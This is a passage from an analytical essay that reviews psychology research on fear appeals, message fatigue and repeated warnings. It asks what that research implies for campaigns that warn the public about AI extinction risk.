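Some of their other comparisons also bear on AI. Messages that stressed both how severe a danger was and how likely it was to reach the listener changed behaviour (interval 0.24 to 0.63), while messages that stressed severity alone had no clear effect on it (−0.08 to 0.42). Human extinction is already about as severe as a danger can be, so an AI campaign would probably gain more by explaining how it could happen in the listener's lifetime than by stressing how bad it would be. Fear also worked better for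 actions people take once (0.43) than for actions they have to keep up (0.21), which suggests it would be better at getting people to ring an MP before a vote than at keeping them in a campaign for ten years.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the upside-down U, using the 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear. Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), but the interval, −0.34 to 0.24, allows for a modest effect in either direction. People who design warnings may overestimate how much additional fear helps. In *Reactions to threatening health messages*, volunteers predicted that very threatening booklets would get better ratings than milder ones and do more to raise people's sense of risk. When other researchers had tested those booklets on actual readers, the milder ones got better ratings and did more to raise readers' sense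 of risk.

### Why researchers still disagree

*Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reviewed much of the same literature and concluded that it does not support the claim that fear appeals have positive effects. The article drew seven published commentaries. Public bodies also disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

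In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, one of the critics reduces Kok and colleagues' case to two claims: no convincing experiment shows that fear works on people with low self-efficacy, and smokers, the usual target of frightening health warnings, have low self-efficacy for quitting. Both claims are compatible with an average effect of 0.29, because that average includes many people who could easily do what the message asked.

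When an experiment offered a choice of comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred one that had seen no message. A frightening leaflet about tetanus also contains facts and advice, so part of the average effect they found may come from being told anything about the topic. The average is also limited because most of the samples measured attitudes or intentions, and the participants' average age was 23.

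Newer studies still rarely measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people shown a flipchart with a fear appeal and people shown one without.

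The figure of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement does not by itself answer Kok and colleagues, because people can believe a remedy works without the message saying so. Allen and Witte point out that people who hear nothing about a remedy rely on their own experience. A Yale student who reads a terrifying account of tetanus knows that doctors give injections, so his perceived efficacy is high even without an efficacy statement. Few people have seen a government halt a profitable technology because of a danger that has not yet materialised, so a listener who hears only about the AI threat may well assume that nothing can be done.

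Experiments that varied efficacy directly give stronger evidence on this question. Tannenbaum and colleagues list nine that report separate results for low-efficacy and high-efficacy groups. In all nine, the more frightening message did better in the high-efficacy group. A rough average weighted by sample size gives an effect of 0.09 with low efficacy and 0.96 with high efficacy. Without one large experiment, by Chu in 1966, these averages fall to −0.02 and 0.69.

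When efficacy was low, the more frightening message did worse than the milder one in six of the nine experiments. Most of those six had few participants, and chance could explain any of the differences. These results favour Kok and colleagues' view that threat without efficacy does little. They are weak evidence that it does harm, but they do not rule it out. Even if the average effect was zero, some people could have acted on the message while others recoiled from it.

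The pattern is less regular in five other experiments on the list, which compared including an efficacy message with leaving it out. Including it made fear more effective in two and less effective in three. Perhaps the participants already had firm ideas about what they could do. If so, forgetting to mention a remedy may weaken a warning less than convincing people that no remedy would work, as some of the gloomier AI warnings do.

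Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals do not backfire, but this finding concerns the average for each category of message. The individual results behind those averages vary much more than chance would produce. In a 1954 analysis by Janis and Feshbach, the frightening message had an effect of −0.68 among 51 anxious students and −0.14 among 80 calmer ones. Allen and Witte found no sign across the wider literature that anxious people respond differently, so this difference may be peculiar to that experiment. A campaign could still reach an audience that reacts badly to a message that works on average.

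### When only governments and companies can act

Unlike a tetanus shot, Denise's phone call helps only if enough other people also ring, the MP listens, Parliament passes the bill, the companies obey it, and developers in other countries don't carry on.

Denise can have far more confidence in the callers as a group than in her own call. To use invented numbers, suppose she thinks that 30,000 calls would raise the bill's chance of passing from 20% to 50%, and that the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth. The callers together would then cut the risk by 6% of its present size (0.3 × 0.2), and Denise's equal share of that would be 0.0002%. Her collective efficacy is fairly high, but she would expect her own call to achieve almost nothing. Telling her "you can stop this" prompts her to do that calculation, whereas she might find "30,000 of us could get this bill through" credible.

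Bada and Nurse find a similar problem with cyber-attacks. They suggest that the public sees a high threat, has little confidence in its ability to respond, is confused about which responses work and finds security measures troublesome. People who believe that outside forces control their lives may also leave protection to the government or their internet provider. The belief that others must provide protection gives people an excuse for weak passwords in computer security, but it is largely correct for AI, since governments and companies do have to act. It could therefore be a reason to put pressure on them.

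In a series of experiments reported in 2016, Jugert, Greenaway and colleagues found that raising people's belief in what a group could achieve for the environment also raised their belief in their own ability to contribute, which in turn strengthened their intention to act. The experiments measured intentions, mostly about everyday environmental behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about a campaign for a treaty. In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole found that dramatic climate images drew people's attention and made the problem seem important, but tended to leave them feeling that they personally could do nothing. This is close to what Witte's fourth case would predict, and it also describes Denise fairly well.

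Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals about the environment or society had an average effect of 0.24, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.45, which is similar to the effect for health. But there were only 13 such samples, and some offered an individual remedy, such as the energy-saving light bulb in two climate experiments by Meijnders and colleagues. In one of these experiments, fear made people more favourable when the arguments for the bulb were strong (d = 0.47) and less favourable when they were weak (−0.27). In the other, fear helped about equally with strong and weak arguments. Frightened people may sometimes examine a proposed remedy closely, so a vague call to "regulate AI" could disappoint those the warning has alarmed.

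A frightening warning may persuade people more when the danger is to their family than when it is to themselves or their nation. In 1965, Powell gave men either a more or a less frightening message about fallout shelters, in which the threat was to the listener himself, his family or the nation. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated that the more frightening version had an effect of −0.52 when the threat was to the listener, 0.84 when it was to his family and 0.01 when it was to the nation. Each figure rests on fewer than 30 men, and only the result for families is clearly different from zero. The difference could still matter for AI campaigners, who usually talk about humanity, which is closer to the nation than to the family. Researchers could cheaply repeat the experiment with an AI message and a few thousand people.

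### Do people avoid messages about their own death?

A warning about extinction is also a warning that the listener will die. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s, people manage their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and to a culture that will outlast them. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe two kinds of defence that the theory predicts. Immediately after a reminder of death, people dispute the information or try not to think about it. Later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they try to feel better about themselves, perhaps by pursuing a long-term goal such as a healthier life.

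A fear appeal that mentions death should therefore work better after a delay than straight away. It should also work better when its advice helps people feel good about themselves, and worse when it asks them to give up something that does, such as a suntan.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing studies that used the word "death" with studies that did not, and reported no support for them. But they treated two averages as equal whenever their confidence intervals overlapped, even though such averages can still differ significantly. On the day of the message, the average effect was 0.16 when the message mentioned death (70 samples) and 0.34 when it did not (124 samples). Comparing those averages directly gives a p-value of about 0.02. When the advice threatened people's self-esteem, the effect was −0.11 when the message mentioned death and 0.48 when it did not (p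 is about 0.04).

Both differences are in the direction that terror management theory predicts, but the evidence for them is weak. With this many comparisons, one or two would probably have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The studies that mention death also cover different subjects from those that do not, and coders counted a message about lung cancer as not mentioning death if the word "death" did not appear. Messages that mentioned death still persuaded people slightly on the same day, and more than two weeks later their average effect was 0.35, so the claim that people simply shut out talk of their own death is too strong.

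The theory's own experiments have a mixed record. In a typical one, published by Greenberg and colleagues in 1994, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than those who wrote about television. Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled 277 experiments on reminders of death in 2010 and found an average effect of r = 0.35 (d of about 0.75), which is very large for a few minutes of writing.

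Many Labs 4, a replication project that Klein and colleagues published in 2022, repeated the 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories. With 1,550 participants after exclusions, it found no effect, whether or not a laboratory had used the original researchers' advice. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski had objected that an earlier version of the analysis included laboratories with smaller samples than the project's plan required. They found some effect in the laboratories with larger samples that had used the advice, but the published version still reported a failure to replicate. One failed replication cannot refute 277 experiments, but the large average is probably partly due to journals' preference for positive results.

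Many Labs 4 tested whether thoughts of death make people defend their country, not whether they make people stop listening to a warning. Its result therefore counts mainly against confident predictions that talk of extinction will strengthen people's existing loyalties. Terror management theory may also fit extinction poorly, because extinction would destroy the culture and descendants that are supposed to make death bearable.

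Most fear-appeal experiments are poor tests of avoidance. Allen and Witte observe that laboratory participants generally had to take in the message, and that nobody knows whether an ordinary television viewer watches a frightening advert to the end or switches channel at once.

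## What happens when frightening warnings are repeated?

Most fear-appeal experiments showed people a message only once, so they provide little evidence about the effects of repetition. Researchers have made conflicting predictions. Fear might build up as each new warning makes the danger seem more real, or fade as people get used to being warned. Or people might grow so weary of the subject that they stop listening, whether or not it still frightens them. In the best test so far, which lasted a week, fear rose and then levelled off. Researchers disagree more about weariness, partly because it is hard to measure.

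### Why fear might grow, fade or drive people away

Repetition makes claims more believable, which might increase fear. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is silly has no reason to fear it. Denise, the school administrator, now gives it a one in twenty chance, and a one in twenty chance of losing her children is frightening.

Fear might fade through habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people saw the same computer security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell, and so did attention. Habituation can also spread from one warning to another. In another study, people who recognised a warning from a trusted website were less likely to read a similar one elsewhere. If AI warnings work the same way, one organisation's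 overused message could make people less likely to read another organisation's warnings. But attention recovers after a break, and changing a warning's appearance slows habituation.

People can also get used to a danger without hearing any warnings. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) examines how North Korean defectors in China live with a constant and largely invisible risk. Some became less afraid because they learned more about the threat and protected themselves more precisely. Others relaxed because nothing bad had happened for a long time. Someone who was afraid of AI in 2023 and is calmer now could have changed for either reason, and a pollster would record the same fall in concern.

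Repeating a claim can make people believe it more but react to it less. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 Americans false headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, over 15 days. On day 16, the participants rated those headlines alongside new ones. They thought the familiar wrongdoings were more likely to be true but slightly less unethical (79.4 out of 100, compared with 80.9 for new ones). The difference in ethical ratings is tiny (d of about 0.12), although judgements generally became more lenient with more repetitions. Repeated accusations that AI companies are reckless might similarly become more believable but provoke slightly less outrage.

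The remaining prediction is that people will turn away. Moe and Ytre-Arne (2026), in *Too much news*, cite a Reuters Institute survey in which 42% of people across many countries said they often or sometimes avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. They interpret this as saturation and not as evidence that people have stopped caring. That would fit Denise, who changes the station but still tells a pollster she is very concerned.

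### A week of frightening climate news

Skurka, Myrick and Yang (2023), in *Fanning the flames or burning out?*, tested these predictions with news about climate change, which, like AI risk, no individual can stop alone. In their first experiment, people read a different threatening news story on each of three consecutive days. Their fear did not weaken, they thought climate change was important throughout, and the stories had no consistent effect on hope. Penn State's *Doom-and-gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences* quotes Myrick as linking the three days of stories to greater fear and less hope, a stronger claim than the paper's summary makes.

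The second experiment lasted seven days and used only headlines, formatted as Twitter posts. BIV's *Does 'doom-and-gloom' climate news motivate or paralyze you?* gives an example. The high-threat version warned summers could become "too hot for humans", above a picture of a melting, smoking Earth. The low-threat version said summers could be warmer than usual for many people and had an ordinary picture of the planet. Participants rated their emotions on an 11-point scale as they read. They also reported how threatened they felt and whether they thought they could do anything about climate change.

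People's fear and their intentions to act on or share what they had read rose at first, then levelled off at around six exposures. Their sense that the issue mattered to them and their belief that they could make a difference rose steadily all week. All of these changes were small. The high-threat headlines frightened people more and made them more willing to share the news, but responses followed the same pattern over time in both groups.

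The rise in efficacy surprised the researchers. Skurka had expected people to feel more helpless each day because the headlines offered no solutions. Witte's extended parallel process model would suggest a similar result, since it predicts that people become defensive when they face a serious threat without a remedy. Skurka tentatively suggests that people cope with an enormous threat by convincing themselves that they have some control over it. If he is right, this belief may comfort people without leading them to act.

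Another possible explanation is that being asked every day whether they could do anything about climate change led participants to think of things they could do. Both groups read climate headlines and answered questions all week, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the headlines from the effect of the questions.

An earlier experiment gives the researchers' view some support. Thomas (2023), in *Examining the Relationship Between Message Repetition, Message Fatigue, Psychological Reactance*, reports that Shi and Smith (2016) showed people fear appeals about melanoma three times. With each repetition, people felt more at risk and more confident that the recommended precautions would work. However, the messages were about preventing melanoma, so it is less surprising that people came to believe in the precautions.

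According to BIV, the participants in both climate experiments were mostly young, mostly female and already "quite concerned" about climate change. The results therefore provide little evidence of how sceptics would respond to a week of alarming news.

### What a week cannot show about years

Fear levelled off at the sixth exposure. If participants saw one headline a day, that left only one day on which fear could have started to fall. The effect of repeated persuasive messages usually follows an inverted U, rising and then falling, which would look like a plateau if the researchers stopped measuring that soon.

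Nobody could detect a slow decline in fear in a seven-day experiment either. If fear fell by half a percent a week, less than half of it would be left after three years (0.995^156 ≈ 0.46).

The participants had also been hearing climate news for years, so they may have mostly habituated to it before the experiment began. Myrick thinks people have got used to gloomy climate reporting. Skurka suggests that any mention of the subject revives feelings they already have, which would explain why mild and alarming headlines had the same effect over time. People hearing about AI takeover for the first time have no such feelings to revive. Their fear might rise more steeply than the participants' did, or they might find the idea too strange to be frightening.

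A week is also too short for a multi-year prediction to fail. Someone who heard in 2023 that disaster could be five years away will eventually notice that the five years have passed, and an experiment on this timescale can't reproduce that.

### Anger and fatigue over two weeks

Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, ran a longer test with adverts against distracted driving. For nearly two weeks, they varied how many adverts people saw each day and compared these people with others who saw control messages. Each person answered more than once, giving 1,416 observations.

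Compared with the control messages, the road-safety adverts made people think harder about the message and provoked more reactance. They did not increase fatigue or change attitudes. The researchers checked whether any of these reactions changed over the two weeks steadily, quickly and then more slowly, or up and then down. Only anger followed one of these patterns, rising steadily with each further exposure.

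Researchers often measure reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts about the message. People in this experiment may therefore have become more annoyed without finding new objections. That would make sense for distracted driving, since hardly anyone has a principled case for texting at the wheel. Someone annoyed by an AI warning can draw on far more counterarguments, including those of several eminent scientists who think the warning is wrong.

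Thomas found a much worse reaction in less time. On four consecutive days, he texted women a message about breast cancer or HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, and surveyed them after each text. Fatigue and reactance rose, and the women became less willing to follow the advice. His analysis suggested that fatigue led to the other two changes.

Skurka and Keating's result is more trustworthy because they had a control group. Every woman in Thomas's experiment received health messages, so he could not tell whether the texts or the repeated surveys had tired them. His main measure of reactance included statements such as "I resist the attempts of others to influence me", which describe personality more than a response to a text message. If agreement with such statements rises within four days, the questionnaire itself probably caused some of the irritation. Of the 636 women who enrolled,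 only 179 completed at least four of the five surveys, and those who tired fastest may have been the first to leave.

### How researchers measure message fatigue

Most researchers use a questionnaire that So, Kim and Cohen published in 2017, or a shortened version of it. It has 17 statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The statements cover the four components of message fatigue. Here is one for each, reworded for AI:

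| Component | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Overexposure | I have lost track of how often I have heard that AI is a serious danger. |
| Redundancy | I can predict what a message about AI risk is going to say. |
| Exhaustion | I am burned out from hearing that AI is a serious danger. |
| Tedium | Messages about AI risk make me want to yawn. |

The statements about overexposure and redundancy describe the messages a person receives, while those about exhaustion and tedium describe how the person feels. *Tailoring dengue health communication* scores the two pairs separately, and an average of all 17 statements can hide the difference between them. Suppose Denise's husband gives a 6 to the nine statements about overexposure and redundancy, because he hears about AI all the time, and a 2 to the other eight, because he doesn't mind. His average is 4.1, almost the same as if he had given every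 statement a neutral 4. Skurka and Keating also concluded, after further analysis of their data, that researchers need to keep fatigue's two dimensions separate.

People can tire of hearing about a danger without tiring of acting on it. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* measures the two separately, with statements such as "I am sick of hearing about COVID-19" for the first and statements about the strain of following the rules for the second. In *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance*, participants averaged 4.2 out of 7 for exhaustion with Covid messages, slightly above the midpoint, but 5.3 for willingness to keep taking precautions. A campaign's supporters could likewise be tired of AI warnings and still attend meetings.

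### Does repetition cause the resistance?

People who report more message fatigue tend to resist the message more. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) pooled 18 studies with 24,236 participants and found an average correlation of −0.25 between fatigue and the results campaigners wanted (d of about −0.52). With a correlation that size, about 58% of the more fatigued half of an audience would also be in the more resistant half, compared with 50% by chance. The studies' results varied a great deal, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation.

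Too many messages may have made people tired, and tiredness may have made them resist, but the resistance could equally have come first. Someone who thinks AI doom is nonsense may feel he has heard enough after two articles, while someone who is worried might read forty and want more. The questionnaire makes it harder to tell which came first, because some of its statements partly measure people's opinions of the subject. The breast cancer version, for example, includes the statement that the importance of knowing one's status is "overtaught". People who think the subject unimportant will probably agree, however little they have heard about it.

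Fatigue scores are also a poor guide to how many messages a person has received. Li and Shen's survey, *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, found that earlier exposure to vaccine messages predicted lower fatigue later. People who intended to look for information in the first round were also less fatigued in the second. Interest in a subject may protect people from tiring of it.

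Asking people how many messages they remember does not reliably show the effect of repetition. Van der Heijden, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *‘Cough and sneeze into your elbow’*, put up posters at four Dutch colleges and universities and asked 1,098 students and staff how often they had seen them, from never to five times or more. The answers were related to people's attitudes and intentions, but people who already cared about infecting others may well have been more likely to remember the posters.

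A study of Covid messages suggests how much other factors can affect the link between message fatigue and support for a policy. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, asked 603 Americans in July 2023 about testing sewage for the virus. The correlation between Covid message fatigue and support for the testing was −0.51. But conservatives and people who cared less about preventing Covid tended to be more fatigued and less supportive. The published correlations imply that among people with the same politics and the same interest in preventing Covid, the link would be about −0.25. This adjustment may remove part of a real effect, because fatigue might itself make people care less. Jeon and Kim's own statistical model, which also includes politics and interest, gives a much stronger link of −0.53.

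The study was also an experiment in which everyone read an explanation of sewage testing, followed by a frightening, hopeful or purely informative message. The frightening messages produced slightly more support for testing than the hopeful ones (4.11 against 3.91 out of 5) and slightly stronger intentions to take precautions (4.18 against 4.02). Both differences have a d of just under 0.2. Whether the messages addressed people as "you" or "we" made no difference.

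Frightened people were less tired of Covid messages (r = −0.18), the opposite of what Jeon and Kim had expected. Hopeful people were also less tired of them (r = −0.32). The researchers suggest that feeling any emotion might relieve fatigue with a subject that has become dull. Equally, tired people may no longer feel much. Participants reported their emotions and fatigue in a single survey after reading the message, so the correlations cannot show which came first.

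The fear was also very mild, averaging only 1.73 among people who read the frightening messages, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). Sewage testing was a new idea within a tired subject, and people who found the message more shocking were more inclined to talk about it (β = 0.34). An AI campaign might get a similar response to a genuinely new development, but participants read only one message in a single sitting, so the study can't show whether the next ten would also seem fresh.

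### How to tell boredom, anger and avoidance apart

People who agree that they are sick of hearing about AI may be bored, angry or frightened. A campaign has to know which, because new material will not help people who feel pressured or are avoiding their own fear.

Questionnaires can identify anger fairly well. In *Development of a rating scale for measuring resistance to persuasive health messages*, Suka, Shimazaki and colleagues (2022) wrote three statements for reactance, such as "I want to protest against the message sender", and three for what they call disengagement, or passive resistance, such as "I am not interested in the topic". They tested the scale on 2,197 Japanese adults, each of whom saw one of three posters encouraging people to discuss their wishes for future medical care.

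Disengagement predicted people's intentions better than reactance did. Among people who found the poster equally persuasive, each extra point on the five-point disengagement scale was associated with 57% lower odds of planning such a conversation, compared with 30% for reactance. A campaign that looks only for angry replies could therefore miss most of the people it puts off. The two scores had a correlation of 0.59, so many people presumably feel some of both.

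The scale cannot distinguish boredom from defensive avoidance, because a person who cannot bear to think about a subject may also say that it doesn't interest her. It would help to ask about fear immediately after the message, before she has had time to suppress it, and to ask whether she thinks anything can be done about the risk. Even then, people who have avoided a fear may sincerely report that they have none.

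A better test is to offer each remedy at random and see who comes back. Suppose a campaign has 1,600 subscribers who have stopped opening its emails about AI risk. It divides them into four groups of 400 and sends each group an email with a different subject line. These invented figures are the percentages who would open it if the whole audience had stopped for the same reason:

| Subject line | If bored | If angry | If avoiding fear |
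|---|---|---|---|
| The usual warning | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A new piece of evidence | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| The usual warning, with no demand on the reader | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| The usual warning, with a vote next week that readers could sway | 20% | 15% | 30% |

With 400 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a ten-point difference. A real audience would include bored, angry and frightened people, so several subject lines might each do a little better than the usual one. The campaign could learn more by asking people about boredom, anger and fear some weeks before the test, then checking whether the subject line about evidence brought back the bored people and the one about the vote brought back the frightened people. Sending some people nothing for two months would be a weaker test, because a break can reduce anger and fear as well as boredom.

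The emails also need to go to people who are free to ignore them. A frightened subscriber who was paid to read the new evidence in a laboratory would read it, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that she had only been bored. The campaign would then send her more alarming evidence, giving her another reason to avoid the emails.

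## Do people who already agree tire first?

Most people who frequently hear the AI warning already believe it. They subscribe to the newsletters and go to the talks, while somebody who finds the idea silly may come across it a few times a year. Believers might therefore tire first, since they hear the message most and have little left to learn. But people also like to hear that they are right. If agreement makes repetition pleasant, opponents should tire first, because every new message gives them something else to argue with. In the experiment that compared the two groups most directly, only opponents tired.

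A group can tire first because it tolerates fewer messages or because it receives them faster. Suppose supporters tire after 40 messages and everyone else after 20. If supporters get one message a week and everyone else gets one a month, supporters will tire after about nine months and everyone else after 20 months, even though supporters tolerate twice as many messages.

### How soon supporters should tire in theory

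The invented formula for the two-factor theory allowed a message to gain up to 10 points as people got to know it. A supporter already knows the argument, so suppose she has only 3 points left to gain but finds repetition just as tedious as a newcomer does:

effect = 3(1 − e^(−n/2)) − 0.1n²

| Exposures | Newcomer (ceiling of 10) | Supporter (ceiling of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 5.92 | 1.50 |
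| 3 | 6.87 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 7.05 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 6.68 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 5.90 | −0.75 |

The effect on the supporter peaks at the second exposure and is negative by the sixth.

This prediction depends heavily on the assumption about tedium. If the supporter found repetition only three-tenths as tedious (0.03n²), her curve would have the same shape as the newcomer's at three-tenths of the height, peaking at the fourth exposure and staying above zero until the tenth. To predict when supporters will tire, researchers therefore need to know both how much they have left to learn and how quickly repetition bores them.

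### When both sides hear the same messages

In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song (2023) tested whether repetition works by making a message easier to process or fails by making people tired of it, and whether the answer depends on what people thought beforehand. Their experiment involved 845 American adults and five different messages about limiting climate change, sent 24 hours apart.

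Repetition made the messages easier to process and less tiring for people who favoured what the messages advocated, and both changes made the messages more persuasive. People who did not favour it found the messages harder to process and more tiring with repetition, and both changes made the messages less persuasive.

Neither result fits the older theories, which predict that repetition makes any message both easier to process and more tiring. So and Song argue that motivation matters too. An opponent may work hard to find faults in each new message, while a supporter can agree with little effort. Interest also seemed to protect people from fatigue in the vaccine survey *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*.

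The results do not fit the low-ceiling formula, under which supporters would have lost most of their gains by the fifth message. So and Song controlled what people read but not how tired it made them, so something else that changed during the experiment may explain part of the link between fatigue and persuasion. Fatigue questionnaires also partly measure disagreement, so some of the opponents' growing fatigue may have been growing disagreement.

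So and Song define "favourable" as favouring what the message advocates, whereas Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned*, a short guide to the study for communicators, describes it as a favourable bias towards scientific authority. The two mostly go together on climate change but often do not on AI, because a person can trust scientists and side with the eminent ones who reject the warning. This experiment cannot show whether such a person would find the tenth AI warning tiring.

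### A sympathetic audience that did tire slightly

In *Framing Climate Change*, Ma (2024) recruited 750 Chinese residents and sent them six climate messages, one every three days. Some received messages about their own responsibility, some about society's, and others a mixture. The 334 who finished were sympathetic from the start, with an average belief in climate change of 5.93 out of 7.

Their fatigue rose slightly, from 3.18 to 3.47 out of 7 (d of about 0.3), while their attitudes became considerably more favourable, from 5.45 to 5.97 (d of about 0.7). Attitudes were highest after the sixth message, although according to the formula that message should have done harm. People can evidently become a little more tired of a subject while becoming more persuaded about it.

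One result does resemble the low-ceiling curve. Among people who received only messages about personal responsibility, the intention to take public action, such as signing a petition or joining an environmental group, rose from 5.41 to 5.60 after the first message but was back at 5.42 by the fourth. It did not fall back like this in the other two groups, and it ended highest, at 5.78, among people who received the mixture. Ma suggests that repeatedly telling people about their individual responsibility may do little for collective action, which would be a problem for AI campaigns because they ask almost entirely for collective action. But this was one of twelve curves, and one could easily have looked different by chance.

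Ma also sorted people by whether they saw climate change as a problem, felt that it involved them, and saw few obstacles to acting on it. Ma calls those who met all three conditions the active public, and their share grew from 53.3% to 73.1%. If that growth is real, continuing to send messages to a mildly sympathetic audience may recruit activists, even if some of the audience are getting tired of the messages. Ma compared fatigue between types of message but not between these segments, so the experiment does not show whether the most active people tired first.

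Everyone received climate messages, so the improvement may have come simply from answering the same questions seven times. It may also reflect who stayed, since more than half of those who started had left by the end. Those who stayed were younger and better educated, and may have been the people who minded the messages least.

Ma attributes the difference from So and Song's result to politics. Americans argue about climate change, so an American supporter may welcome some backing. Most people in China accept that climate change is real and serious, so another message repeats what everybody already knows. If Ma is right, supporters of AI warnings should be fairly patient with repeated messages for now, because people still argue about AI risk, but they might get bored once most people agree with them.

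### People who know the danger well

People may tire of warnings because they are familiar with the danger, rather than because they agree with the campaign. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the Taiwanese survey *Tailoring dengue health communication*. Taiwan's government runs the same dengue campaign nationwide, but the south had more than 98% of locally acquired cases between 1998 and 2023. In late 2023, 814 adults rated how far they agreed with nine statements about being tired of dengue messages. On every statement, southerners were 5 to 12 percentage points more likely than people elsewhere to agree or give a neutral answer.

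The researchers think southerners have become used to the danger. They did not test the regional difference statistically, although gaps of around ten points are larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. A bigger problem is the sample, which they recruited through their own social media networks. The southerners were eight years older on average, and 22% of them had no more than a high-school education, compared with 7% elsewhere. Less educated southerners reported more exhaustion and boredom than other southerners, so education may explain part of the gap.

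Southerners may also have heard about dengue more often than people elsewhere. The official campaign was the same everywhere, but southerners hear about the disease from neighbours who catch it too, and the survey did not count the messages each person had seen. Similarly, AI researchers and people who follow the field closely get a campaign's warnings about AI on top of daily AI news.

The same survey contains some evidence for the opposite view. In the low-risk regions, people who thought they were less likely than others to catch dengue felt more overexposed to the messages than people who thought their risk was average. They seem to have tired of the messages because they did not think the warning applied to them.

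*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers evidence about familiarity with AI risk itself. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

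Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
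|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Prior familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the talk, so already being more convinced does not seem to explain why the well-read changed their estimates less. More likely, they had heard the arguments before and had already made up their minds about them. This fits the low ceiling in the formula, since people who know the argument have less to gain from hearing it again. It is not evidence about tedium, because someone can enjoy a familiar talk without changing their opinion.

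Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend an event with an alarming title and may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates afterwards. The average starting estimate of 50% is far above what most people, or most AI researchers, would give. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk may have understated how much they knew beforehand. The fall among experts is based on two people.

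### What repetition can still do for believers

A supporter who cannot become much more convinced may still become more likely to act. Berger and Mitchell (1989) found that people who had seen an advert repeatedly could recall their attitudes more easily and held them more confidently than people who had seen it once, and that their attitudes better predicted their later behaviour. In these respects, their attitudes resembled those formed from direct experience. Repetition could therefore be valuable for AI warnings, because nobody has direct experience of an AI takeover.

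Denise, the school administrator, is already very concerned about AI but votes on other issues. She might not need any more persuading. To affect her vote, her concern would have to come to mind in the polling booth, and repetition might help with that without changing her answer to a pollster. Campaign staff who measured only her agreement would see no effect from the repeated messages. But Berger and Mitchell studied attitudes that people had just formed from adverts, and an opinion she has held for three years may not strengthen in the same way.

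The Harvard audience is slight evidence that agreement can grow stronger. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% did afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%.

Based on So and Song's experiment, a Harvard Chan School guide advises communicators to repeat a message to people who agree with it, to get them to act, and to find another strategy for people who don't. The advice about repetition goes further than the evidence the guide describes, which is about people's support for climate measures, not whether they acted.

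Repetition can also make claims seem truer to believers, including claims they reject. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, showed people a series of statements about climate and weather for eight seconds each. Some of the climate claims matched the views of climate scientists and others those of sceptics. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, people rated how true those statements and some new ones were, from 1 to 6. These are the averages for people who accepted climate science:

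| Claims | Experiment | New | Seen once before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' | First (47 people) | 3.57 | 4.32 |
| Scientists' | Second (110 people) | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Sceptics' | First | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| Sceptics' | Second | 3.18 | 3.78 |

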